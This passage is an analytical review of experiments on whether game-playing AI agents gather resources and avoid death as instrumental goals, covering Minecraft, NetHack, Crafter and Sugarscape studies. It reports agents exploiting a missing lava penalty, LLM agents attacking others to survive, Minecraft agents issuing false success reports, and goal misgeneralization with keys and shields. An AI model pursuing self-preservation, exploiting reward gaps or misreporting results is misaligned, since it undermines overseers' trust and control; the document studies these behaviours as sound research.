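| 27 h 14 min | The dragon died | |

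Two hobby projects had already reported killing the dragon with language models. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level tools for Minecraft. The other played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world known to suit fast play. Faldor and colleagues supplied no such help, so the Gemini run is better evidence that a model can work out for itself what to gather and in what order.

This is still only one run, though it was the first they launched, so we can't use it to estimate how often the set-up would succeed. Mineflayer made gathering easier too, because it reports blocks hidden behind solid rock. An agent that needs iron can go straight to it, while a person has to search. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Gemini 4 Argon also already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft. The run shows that the model could turn this knowledge into a working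 supply plan, but not that it could discover the value of wood in a game nobody had written about.

### Why the team collected what it did

Most of the supplies Faldor and colleagues mention have an obvious use in the plan. Early on, a player called gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, and later brought buckets. Flint goes into the tool that lights the Nether portal, and buckets carry the water and lava that make obsidian. A player that dies comes back at its bed, so a bed near the work saves a long walk.

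Another player, janesick, burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder, exactly the number needed for twelve eyes. The team took more than six hours to get blaze powder back to the ordinary world. Another time, a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of items on the ground. Later a third player, auratian, drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. Two players told the fourth, bulicame, exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and it picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

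The 15 pearls in the chest were three more than the portal needed, which looks like a sensible reserve given losses like these. Some of the spares had a clear use in finding the portal. A player finds it by throwing an eye and watching which way it flies, and each thrown eye has a one-in-five chance of breaking. Janesick threw two. With only twelve pearls, the team would have had a 36 per cent chance of losing at least one eye in those throws and having to go back for another pearl.

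The agents pooled supplies in chests and posted the coordinates for one another, though chests weren't in their instructions. An agent that brings back ten pearls when it needs three for itself may therefore be gathering for its teammates. Since a single agent's inventory could look excessive or empty for good reasons, we would have to compare the team's total stock with its shared goal to decide whether it collected a surplus.

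Gyldenia became the team's supplier, gathering food and other goods while janesick made tools and auratian worked on the portal. It seems to have gathered more because of the role it took on in chat, not because of a drive to gather. Ten minutes into the run, janesick proposed roles, auratian answered with a different plan within a minute, and gyldenia agreed. Differences in training can't explain the extra gathering, since all four players ran on the same model with nearly the same instructions. When the team later needed something else, gyldenia stopped being mainly a supplier and destroyed six of the ten crystals that were healing the dragon.

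Those crystals stood on tall pillars of obsidian. Auratian worked out that the players could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside a pillar, climbing up, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. Dirt is among the least valuable things in Minecraft, but it replaced a tool that takes several steps to make. The players changed the list to fit the new plan. If they had been inclined to collect whatever ranks high in the tech tree, we might expect them to have gone back for better equipment.

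The players' behavior after the dragon died also hints that they gathered because their plan required it. The session went on for about another day, but they ran only 56 more programs, about as many as they had been running every half hour. A strong drive to gather should have kept them gathering. However, a coding agent that has met its only objective may simply stop acting, which would leave little chance to observe such a drive. Faldor and colleagues don't report what the 56 programs did. A version of the lake test that gave the team a second objective would tell us more.

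### A win in NetHack

Recipes help much less in NetHack. Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) chose the game for a similar reason. They thought researchers had tested language-model agents mainly on Minecraft, where long-term planning is fairly straightforward. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* introduced NetPlay as the first language-model agent to play NetHack without training on it.

Early results were poor. BALROG scores progress in the *NetHack Learning Environment* from 0 per cent at the start of the game to 100 per cent for winning it. OpenAI's o1-preview did best among an early group of models, with an average of 1.57 per cent. The best single game in that group ended on the third dungeon level.

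Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026 on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Kenny had spent months building tools to help models play, but this time the model wrote all the code for its own tools. It played through a text terminal, kept its memory in files and could consult the game's source code.

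A normal NetHack win requires the Amulet, the three items that open the way to it, and seven candles for one of those items, the candelabrum, so the agent must have collected all of these. A hero may pass a shop selling candles early in the game, tens of levels above where they are needed, when they do little except give light. A player who buys all seven there is planning so far ahead that a discount factor of 0.99 would shrink the eventual reward to almost nothing. A language model can plan this purchase if it has read, or looked up, what the candles are for.

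Food, armour and escape items are optional, so it is harder to tell from the outcome why an agent gathered them. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, a strong fighter who starts with a good sword and a shield, and so had less need of early supplies than most heroes. It also had a reason to be selective, because a heavy load slows the hero down. The hero's final inventory would show which items the agent had kept, but not whether it took each one for a plan, because a guide recommended it or because it happened to be lying there. Finding out would require comparing each pickup with what the agent had written beforehand.

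The win may also owe a lot to luck. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe wins by hand-written programs and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow and reliant on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and were promoting its system, so they had a reason to play down earlier wins. Still, one win in three attempts with an easy role doesn't establish that Astra manages supplies reliably.

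Their system can find a winning line of play within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons. Because it can try many continuations of the same game, it has much less need for the spare food and escape items that protect a hero with one life. In 2019, a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won in record time by predicting the game's random numbers. A win is therefore weak evidence of prudent gathering unless we also know how the player achieved it.

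### Reading the gathering off the plan

Language-model agents often write down why they are gathering something, whereas for agents trained by reward alone, we have to infer the reason from their behaviour or the inside of their networks. If an agent writes that it needs six blaze rods for twelve eyes of ender, then collects six and leaves, its plan explains why it went, how many it collected and when it stopped, so we don't need to assume a learned drive to gather. Much of the Gemini run fits this pattern, and it is the clearest case of planned gathering in any of the three games.

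A program that mines iron until the inventory holds four pieces controls the character while it runs, and anyone can read in the code when it will stop. This makes its goal easier to identify than that of VPT's network, which chose every small movement, so a description of its goal could be wrong at any step. It is still unclear why the language model wrote that program and not another.

The model may have copied a routine from text. Nearly every beginner's guide to Minecraft starts with cutting wood, so a model could put wood first because Minecraft plans usually begin that way. It might then add a plausible reason, such as needing tools. As long as every goal needs wood, following this routine would look exactly like planning. The dirt pillars are evidence against a purely copied plan, but climbing on stacked dirt is a familiar trick among human players, and the model may have read about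 that too.

The written plan may also have little to do with what the agent does next. The Gemini run included two false reports. A faulty branch in auratian's code made the program announce a success that hadn't happened, and auratian corrected it two minutes later. Janesick burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder and one second later reported coming back with it, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. Both reports were about results, not reasons, but they show how easily an agent's words can fail to match its situation. The grid-navigating models of Luo and colleagues showed a related mismatch inside the network.

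The four players also gave no public reason for much of what they did. They sent 229 chat messages before the win, about one for every twelve programs. Their private reasoning came to about four million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but even a complete record of it would show only what the model wrote before acting, not whether the agent would have acted differently if it had written something else.

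An experimenter can test whether an agent's written plan determines what it gathers. After the agent writes a plan that includes wood, the experimenter deletes the wood and changes the goal to one that doesn't need any. If the agent still writes a program to cut trees, the plan was not the cause. A second version would change the recipes, as *Mars* does in Crafter, and give the agent the new ones. An agent that plans from the rules it is given should start collecting diamonds for its table, while one that relies on what it read in training will keep collecting wood. The same checks could be run on GPT-6 Astra, which spent several hours growing potatoes in another Minecraft test, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

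## Hunger, health and the avoidance of death

Players need food and water to survive and pursue any other goal, so these seem to be the clearest instrumental goals in these games. However, an agent trained on reward gains from staying alive only if it expects more reward to come, and in Crafter its expected future reward can be negative.

### When staying alive pays

In training, death normally ends the episode, so the agent forfeits whatever reward it would have gone on to earn. Suppose an agent can expect a discounted reward of V if it survives the next few steps, and the game deducts a further penalty D if it dies. Something that lowers its risk of death from p to q is then worth

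(p − q) × (V + D)

minus the cost of the time it takes. If a shelter cuts the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, V is 5 and there is no penalty, the shelter is worth 1. If V is zero, the shelter is worth nothing, and if V is negative, the agent does better without it.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the best action. The paper treats death as a permanent state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative and the agent has something to gain by living, it never takes an action that leads to certain death. If every reward it receives while alive is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting a constant from the rewards it receives while alive can therefore turn an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks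 death, although the same change would not affect its choices if death were impossible.

Crafter has both positive and negative rewards. The player starts with nine points each of health, food, water and energy. In the game's code, which Hafner (2021) released with the paper, food falls by one point every 26 steps, water every 21 and energy every 31 while the player is awake. While any of these three is at zero, the player loses a health point every 16 steps. Otherwise the player regains one every 26 steps, up to the maximum of nine.

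A player who never drinks runs out of water after 189 steps and dies at around step 340, even if no monster harms it. The trained agent in *CrafterDojo* typically needed more than twice that long to find a diamond. Water is very valuable early in an episode, when most of the achievements are still ahead.

The situation changes once the agent has unlocked everything. The only rewards left are 0.1 for each health point it regains and −0.1 for each one it loses, and a player at full health has to lose a point before it can regain one. If it loses a point now and regains it 25 steps later, with γ at 0.99, the two rewards are worth

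−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ −0.02

The penalties for losing health and the rewards for regaining it would cancel out if future rewards were not discounted. Because they are discounted, an agent with nothing left to achieve can expect slightly less than zero reward from staying alive, and exactly zero from dying if death carries no penalty.

### Deaths in lava

The PPO agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* behaved much as this calculation suggests. Of its 10,000 recorded episodes, 69.0 per cent ended in lava and only five reached the time limit. Lava ended 78.0 per cent of the episodes in which the agent had found a diamond and 64.2 per cent of the others. Just before the agent entered lava, its value estimate was negative in 71.8 per cent of cases and its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2 per cent, but it still had full health in 57.2 per cent.

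Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent recognised that it was about to lose health and ended the episode first. They report that lava in Craftax-Classic kills the player without any negative reward, whereas each health point lost to hunger or monsters carries a penalty of 0.1. For a player with full health and no water, dying of thirst carries a discounted penalty of about 0.44.

In the original Crafter, entering lava would be a poor choice for the same player. Hafner's code sets the player's health to zero when it enters lava, so a player at full health immediately loses 0.9 in reward. Hafner saw no need for a separate penalty for dying because the lost health already reduces the agent's reward. That reasoning fails in Craftax-Classic if the reward there doesn't count health lost to lava, and the agent seems to have discovered this omission.

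Many of these deaths came before the agent had found a diamond, which would have earned it a reward of 1. With γ at 0.99, however, a one-in-three chance of finding one 300 steps later is worth only 0.016, and losing and regaining one health point lowers the discounted return by more than that. With γ at 0.997, as in DreamerV3, the same chance is worth 0.14, and losing and regaining the point lowers the return by only 0.007. An agent trained with that discount factor should have more reason to stay alive, though the study didn't test one.

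Some of the deaths were probably accidents. Crafter's mountains contain both ore and lava, so an agent looking for diamonds often has to walk near lava. In more than a quarter of cases, the value estimate was not negative. The low supplies suggest that most entries into lava were not accidents, but supplies may often be low at that stage of an episode. It would help to know how often the agent avoided lava in similar states.

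Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, and it stopped ending its episodes this way. This fits the formula above, since V + D is now about 1.98 instead of −0.02. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid accidents, so the result doesn't show how many of the earlier deaths were deliberate.

The agent with the penalty also found diamonds and ate plants more often. Part of that gain may have come from its different training schedule, in which the learning rate fell to zero over 10 billion steps, while the original agent's was still near its starting value at that point. Ten times more training without any penalty also raised the original agent's success rate, from 20 to 53 per cent for eating a plant and from 31 to 42 per cent for diamonds.

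The lava deaths are also evidence about gathering. The agent drank in essentially every episode, so it could replenish its water, yet at least one of its supplies had run down before almost every death in lava. An agent with a drive to keep its supplies up, regardless of their use, should have looked for water or a cow.

### What water is worth to a thirsty agent

The same value network gave water and food a high value when the agent needed them. Naderi and colleagues took states from five steps before the agent drank, with water in view, and altered them as in their inventory tests. They set health to two or nine, set the water level to zero or nine, and either left the visible water in place or replaced it with grass. The value that the network gave to the visible water is

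Δ(h, r) = V(h, r, water) − V(h, r, no water)

where h is health and r is the water level. They expected this difference to be positive and at its largest when the agent was both weak and thirsty. They ran the same test for food by removing every visible cow.

| Check | Water | Food |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| The resource raises the estimate for a weak agent with none left | 94.5% | 99.5% |
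| It raises it more than for a weak agent with a full level | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| It raises it more than for a healthy agent with none left | 85.6% | 83.5% |

A random ranking would meet all the conditions about 20 per cent of the time. The network gives a lake a higher value when the agent is thirsty, and usually a higher value still when the agent is also close to death. An agent with two health points and no water dies within about 32 steps, so a drink can save all the reward it would earn after that.

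These results are compatible with the deaths in lava. The test used only the first suitable drink or meal in each episode, when the agent probably had many achievements left to unlock. Later, with little left to gain, the same network could give a negative estimate for staying alive. Because the test came early, the agent also often hadn't yet received the reward of 1 for its first drink or first cow. That reward could explain why a visible lake raised the estimate, but not why the increase was larger for a thirsty agent, because a first drink earns the reward at any water level.

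Crafter also limits what we can learn about hoarding from how agents gather food and water, because the player can't carry either. Eating and drinking only refill the player's own levels, which stop at nine, so an agent can't build up a larger reserve.

### Shelters and plantations

In Crafter, a group of plants is the closest thing to a food reserve. Hafner trained DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, for 50 million steps. The agent sometimes planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit. It also spent the night in caves, or dug its own and closed the entrance with stones.

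The shelters are easy to explain from the rules. A zombie's blow removes two health points from a player who is awake and seven from one who is asleep, so a single attack at night can reduce the reward by 0.7 and leave the player with two health points. Closing off a cave takes a few stones, so it makes sense for an agent to keep some for the evening, even if it has no crafting left to do.

Hafner interprets the plantations as a way to secure a steady food supply. The agent might also have planted them to earn the achievement for eating a plant. A sapling takes more than 300 steps to ripen, and a cow or monster standing next to it can destroy it first, so planting several makes it more likely that one survives. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the agent kept tending its plants after the first meal, since only that meal is directly rewarded. Hafner does not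 say how often the agent built plantations, so we know only that an agent can learn to produce food in advance, not that it usually does.

Hafner's two agents trained only on exploration bonuses drank in 49 and 52 per cent of episodes, compared with 9 per cent for random actions. But they ate a cow in less than 1 per cent of episodes, so they may have drunk because drinking was new to them rather than to stay alive.

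### Paying a Minecraft agent to survive

One small research team tested more directly whether survival has to be rewarded. It took a version of VPT that had already learned to pursue a diamond pickaxe and trained it further with different rewards.

In the first experiment, the agent earned 2 points for each new patch of ground it explored, 100 for each new kind of landscape and 0.0002 for each step it stayed alive. It lost 2 points for each unit of damage and 300 for dying. With VPT's discount factor of 0.999, the reward for being alive adds up to at most 0.2, so the main incentives to survive were the death penalty and the rewards for further exploration. The team started 70 per cent of the episodes at night because agents tend to die at night and restart in daylight, which would otherwise have left them little practice in the dark.

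The agent reportedly learned to avoid monsters, falls and drowning, and to behave differently by day and by night. The team gave no survival times or death rates, so we can't tell how large the improvement was.

Another agent earned reward only for collecting items, with 1 point for common ones such as wood and dirt, 5 for coal, iron ore and planks, and 25 for rarer ones. Since a dead agent collects nothing, the team wanted to see whether this reward alone would lead it to learn to survive. It gathered well but didn't learn to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying at night or when hungry.

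The team thought that the link between items and survival was too indirect for the agent to discover, and that the starting policy had no eating or sheltering behavior to build on. Both explanations are plausible, but it may also be that hiding did not increase the agent's discounted reward. A Minecraft night lasts about 10,000 steps, and with γ at 0.999, an item collected after waiting out the night is worth about 1/22,000 of one collected now. Sheltering until morning would therefore not make sense, though running from a zombie still would, because it protects the reward of the next minute or so.

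Hunger is an even weaker learning signal. According to *Tutorial:Hunger management*, a Minecraft wiki guide, starvation can kill a player only on the Hard and Hardcore settings. On easier settings, a hungry player stops healing and eventually can't sprint, but dies only if something else kills it. The agent would then have to connect a death caused by a zombie with its failure to eat much earlier.

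In a third experiment, the team tried to teach the agent in five phases to make an iron sword, with separate rewards for materials in each phase. The agent either kept its old behaviour or began to wander at random. The team attributed this to a mesa-optimizer in VPT, a learned process inside the network that searches for ways to reach its own goal, and said this goal had overridden the new rewards.

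One simpler explanation is that the training penalized departures from the earlier policy, which would preserve old habits with or without an inner goal. Another is that each phase lasted only 10,000 game ticks, which is shorter than any one of the millions of ten-minute episodes that Baker and colleagues had used. An agent that rarely earns a new reward in that time has little to learn from. If an agent found new ways to reach its old goal when the familiar ones stopped working, that would be evidence for an inner optimizer. Merely repeating earlier behavior fits a task routine better.

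The rewards for the sword may also have discouraged survival. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 for dying. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, an agent that lives forever without further reward loses a discounted total of 100 points, twice the penalty for dying immediately. An agent that couldn't find the materials would therefore have scored higher by dying early, although the team meant the penalty for each step to encourage speed.

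### Respawning and permanent death

In the Gemini team's Minecraft run, dying didn't end the task. Players came back at their beds, having lost mainly time and the items they were carrying. They died 605 times, mostly to monsters, which is about once every eleven minutes for each player. The dragon caused 69 of those deaths.

Faldor and colleagues report that the players sometimes died on purpose. Jumping into the void was a quick way back from the End to the ordinary world. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped within six minutes so that the game would unload the empty End and reset a stuck dragon.

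Unlike the PPO agent, which died in Craftax-Classic's lava when it had almost nothing left to gain, the Gemini players died to get on with their task. Self-preservation is useful for most goals only if death stops the agent from pursuing them, and death hardly stopped these players because they could respawn at a well-placed bed. Food mattered less for the same reason. The team's bread helped injured players heal, but on Easy difficulty they couldn't have starved to death without it.

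Death in NetHack is permanent, and hunger limits how long the hero can wait. The hero begins with 900 points of nutrition and normally uses one per turn. A food ration restores 800. GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns. At the normal rate, that would require about 45 rations' worth of food, or less if the hero relieved hunger by prayer or slowed it with magic. Heroes in NetHack can carry food for later, which Crafter does not allow.

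| Setting | What happens after death | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | The episode ends | Future reward, and 0.1 for each health point |
| Lava in Craftax-Classic | The episode ends | Future reward only |
| Gemini run in Minecraft | The player returns to its bed | Time, and often the items it carried |
| NetHack | The game ends | All progress towards winning |

Whether an agent's stock of food or armour is excessive therefore depends on the game. Five spare rations may be prudent in NetHack but pointless for a Minecraft player that can't starve. An experimenter who wants to count surplus has to know what an agent loses when it dies before deciding how large a reserve is sensible.

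### Language models with a limited supply of energy

The Gemini team had a goal that explained most of what it did. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models no goal and placed them in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still. It gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source and dies if its energy runs out. The instructions explained these rules and the possible actions, which in some experiments included sharing energy, reproducing and killing other agents for their energy.

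The agents gathered energy anyway. When it played alone, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, though moving at every step would have used only 400. This doesn't necessarily show a drive to gather, because the agent had no other goal to neglect and didn't know how long its supply had to last. In a longer experiment with many agents, those on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those on GPT-4o kept exploring.

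One printed example also shows an agent failing to act on its stated priority. With 343 units in hand and ten energy sources in view, the agent wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation", but then stayed where it was.

Two further experiments threatened the agents' survival. In the first, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. In the second, an agent was told to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps and warned that it would soon die if it stepped into the poison on the way.

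| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was in a game | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

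Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models a survival instinct, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results don't fit a single instinct very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to survive in half of its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, yet it never attacked and gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both among the larger models, never attacked.

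Refusing to cross the poison may not have gone against the task. Agents that followed the instruction usually advanced 14 steps on the safe path. The three models that always obeyed averaged 6.7 steps through the poison, so they apparently died before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected this had no way to complete the task, so it lost nothing by refusing. A clearer test would let the agent deliver the treasure before dying, so that obedience conflicted with survival.

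Every rate is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. With six trials, a change as large as GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one, after the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added, would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the drop is real, the attacks depended heavily on how the prompt described the situation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

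Whether an agent short of resources should be cautious depends partly on how much time it has left. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed agents that have to stop when their resources reach zero. With ample resources, the best policy is to take the action with the highest expected reward. When resources are low and a long time remains, it is usually better to play safe, because running out would forfeit a lot of future reward. If little time remains, it can be better to gamble, since the agent can't lose more than it has.

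They illustrate this with a coin game. A player starts with $1 and has three rounds. In each round, the player can take a sure $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10. A player who runs out of money has to stop but owes nothing. Flipping first gives an average final total of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the sure dollar first. Over ten rounds, taking the sure dollar first is better.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the game to five language models as an illustration, not to measure rates. All five took the sure dollar in the ten-round version. In the three-round version, the three reasoning models flipped the coin when told to think as long as they needed, and took the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning also took the sure dollar. Their answers show that they did so because they compared the average winnings of a single round and treated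 going broke as something to avoid, without working out that the coin was the better bet.

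## Whether training can turn gathering from a means into an end

Most of the agents described so far gathered things because it earned reward, either directly or through what it made possible. An agent with a gathering drive, for which gathering has become an end, would keep gathering after it stopped leading to reward. Training works against such a drive only when the agent meets situations where gathering wastes its time. We can estimate how much reward an agent loses by gathering in those situations, and a few experiments show what agents learn when needless gathering doesn't reduce their reward.

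### The cost of always gathering

Suppose a goal-conditioned agent trains in a world with Crafter's rules. The goal requires wood in a fraction p of its episodes. Collecting the wood takes k steps, the rest of the task takes d steps, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. We can compare an agent that plans, and so collects wood only when the goal requires it, with one that always collects wood first.

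When the goal requires wood, both agents earn a discounted reward of γᵏ⁺ᵈ. When it doesn't, the planner earns γᵈ and the other agent still earns only γᵏ⁺ᵈ, so the detour costs it a share 1 − γᵏ of what it could have had. Averaged over all goals, the share it loses is

L = (1 − p)(1 − γᵏ)

With k at 50 and γ at 0.99, a useless detour costs about 40 per cent of the reward. The average loss depends heavily on how often the agent has a goal that doesn't need wood:

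| Goals that need wood | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 (DreamerV3) | γ = 0.999 (VPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 7% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary Crafter agent belongs in the bottom row. About a third of the game's achievements don't need wood, but every episode offers all the achievements, so wood is always worth having. Of the 21 achievements other than collecting wood, 13 need it. If an experimenter instead set one of these 21 at a time, chosen at random, the loss at γ = 0.99 would be about 15 per cent.

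The formula assumes that every goal is equally valuable and always within reach, that gathering is safe, that wood helps only with goals that require it, and that no other goal follows. Danger near the trees would raise the loss, and a later goal that needs wood would lower it. The formula also averages percentages, giving each goal equal weight. As a share of total reward, the losses in the first column would be 25 and 3 per cent instead of 20 and 2, because goals that don't need wood bring reward sooner and so count for more.

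The 2 per cent loss is an average over twenty episodes, with a loss of 40 per cent in one and none in the other nineteen. An average loss this small could easily disappear in the noise of training. The network could still learn a lot from the one episode if its behaviour depends on its goal, but if it makes little use of the goal, it would learn mainly from the other nineteen. The formula therefore measures how strongly training discourages useless gathering, but not whether this is enough to prevent it.

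It also leaves out how much the agent gathers. Even if every goal needs some wood, an agent that spends 50 extra steps collecting a surplus loses 40 per cent of its reward every time. Training should discourage that, unless resources are so scarce that the agent can never collect too much.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent under that kind of scarcity. In their maze game, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019, the agent collects keys to open chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless.

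After 200 million training steps, a PPO agent without memory routinely went out of its way in the test mazes to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this while chests stayed closed.

Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected. They show that its average return was much lower in the test mazes, but the extra keys may account for only part of the difference, because chests are also harder to find when there are fewer of them. They used a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by just 2 per cent. Even if training had included a few spare keys, the agent would have had little reason to leave them.

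"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The paper suggests that this happened partly because keys are more common than opened chests, which makes collecting them easier to learn.

The agent's behaviour could reflect a drive to gather keys, but a task routine explains it almost as well. The test changed the number of keys but kept the goal, the style of maze and the look of the keys the same, so a habit of heading for any visible key would have produced the same result. The agent's attempts to reach the inventory display suggest such a habit, though an agent with a drive to gather keys would have done the same if it mistook the display for part of the maze.

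It is also unclear which part of the agent would hold the new end. Langosco and colleagues studied this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent's value estimate was highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right, away from the highest-valued spot, all 114 times it got that far. A maze agent's policy could likewise treat keys as an end while its value estimates did not, or the other way round.

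### How many exceptions an agent needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt keys and chests as a simpler grid game and varied how often agents met spare keys in training. Most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained on a fixed random mix still put keys ahead of chests unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels had spare keys.

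The threshold was much lower in some other games. In a maze where a mouse had to learn to look for cheese rather than the dish that usually held it, 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, agents improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels. The formula for L can't predict such differences, because they also depend on what is easy for a network to learn.

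Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a general result for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, assuming that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one make up a share of training no larger than ε, at least one of these acceptable policies pursues the wrong goal perfectly in the test. For wood, always gathering is acceptable whenever L is at most ε. If ε is 2 per cent and a detour reduces the return by 40 per cent, always gathering remains acceptable even when about one goal in twenty is an exception. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely this is.

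They then tried training methods that seek out the exceptions. These methods use regret, the best return possible on a level minus the return the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

An algorithm keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret on levels that contain them, so the algorithm should give it more of those levels until it learns to leave the keys alone. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible method prevented this behavior even when only one level in 100,000 had spare keys.

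That calculation is rarely possible outside small games. With the agent's best past score on each level used instead, the same method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary random training. An agent that has never done well on a level with few chests gives the algorithm no sign that it could do better there.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning does not inevitably turn a useful item into an end. The same kind of network learned to collect keys selectively once its training included enough levels where being selective earned more reward. The equivalent remedy for the agent that chops wood before walking to a lake is to train it on more tasks where the goal is to reach a lake.

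### Shields without monsters

Keys still had some use during the test in keys and chests, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studied a resource that could become useless. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Picking up an apple earns 1 point, picking up a shield earns nothing, and running into a monster without a shield loses 1 point. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster.

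Agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps were all tested for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely experienced a situation where shields were useless. In the longer test, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, collecting fewer apples as a result. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100- or 200-step episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

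This is better evidence than the keys and chests example that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. The agent had never earned a reward for picking up a shield, and it could see the whole grid, so it had no need to prepare for hidden monsters. It also lost reward by collecting shields. Shah and colleagues found the pattern in results averaged over eight training runs for each episode length, and they tested each trained agent 100 times.

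Still, the agents trained on short episodes did collect apples, though fewer than the other agents. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour in the middle of a range from pursuing the intended goal to always preferring shields. The experiment never gave the agents a different goal, so it can't show whether they would have collected shields while pursuing one.

### When the reward pays for the means

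Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that chops trees, in a grid of 10 by 10 cells with at most ten trees. Each tree earns 1 point and disappears when the agent chops it. At every step, a new tree appears with probability

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

where n is the number of trees still standing. With five trees left, a new one appears about every four or five steps, and with one left, about every twelve. With none left, it takes a million steps on average. The agent does best if it chops less when trees are scarce.

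The agent learned in 256 copies of this world, with no resets. At first it was too clumsy to do much damage. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the copies and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees remained. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forests never grew back.

The agent gathered too many trees because nothing in its early training had taught it restraint. But it was rewarded for gathering trees, so gathering them was never a means to anything else. The experiment is useful as a warning about overharvesting, but it is much weaker evidence than the shield example that a means can become an end.

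However, many designers reward a means alongside the end it serves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go, even for an agent that maximises its average reward perfectly. In the paper's example, an agent waits in a common state until it can move to an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to a terminal goal, which gives a large reward but sends it back to the common state.

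Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and reaching the terminal goal earns 20 points. A full round then earns 19 points in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the designers try to help by giving the agent 1 point for each step at the instrumental goal instead of subtracting 1, a full round earns 21 points, or 0.21 per step. But an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 point per step, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay there permanently, which earns −1 per step under the original reward.

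Marklund and colleagues expect training to turn a means into an end when the end is hard to reach repeatedly and the means is easy. Crafter largely avoids this problem for wood because it rewards only the first log in each episode. The dense version of MineRL's diamond task rewards every log, so it is more vulnerable to the problem.

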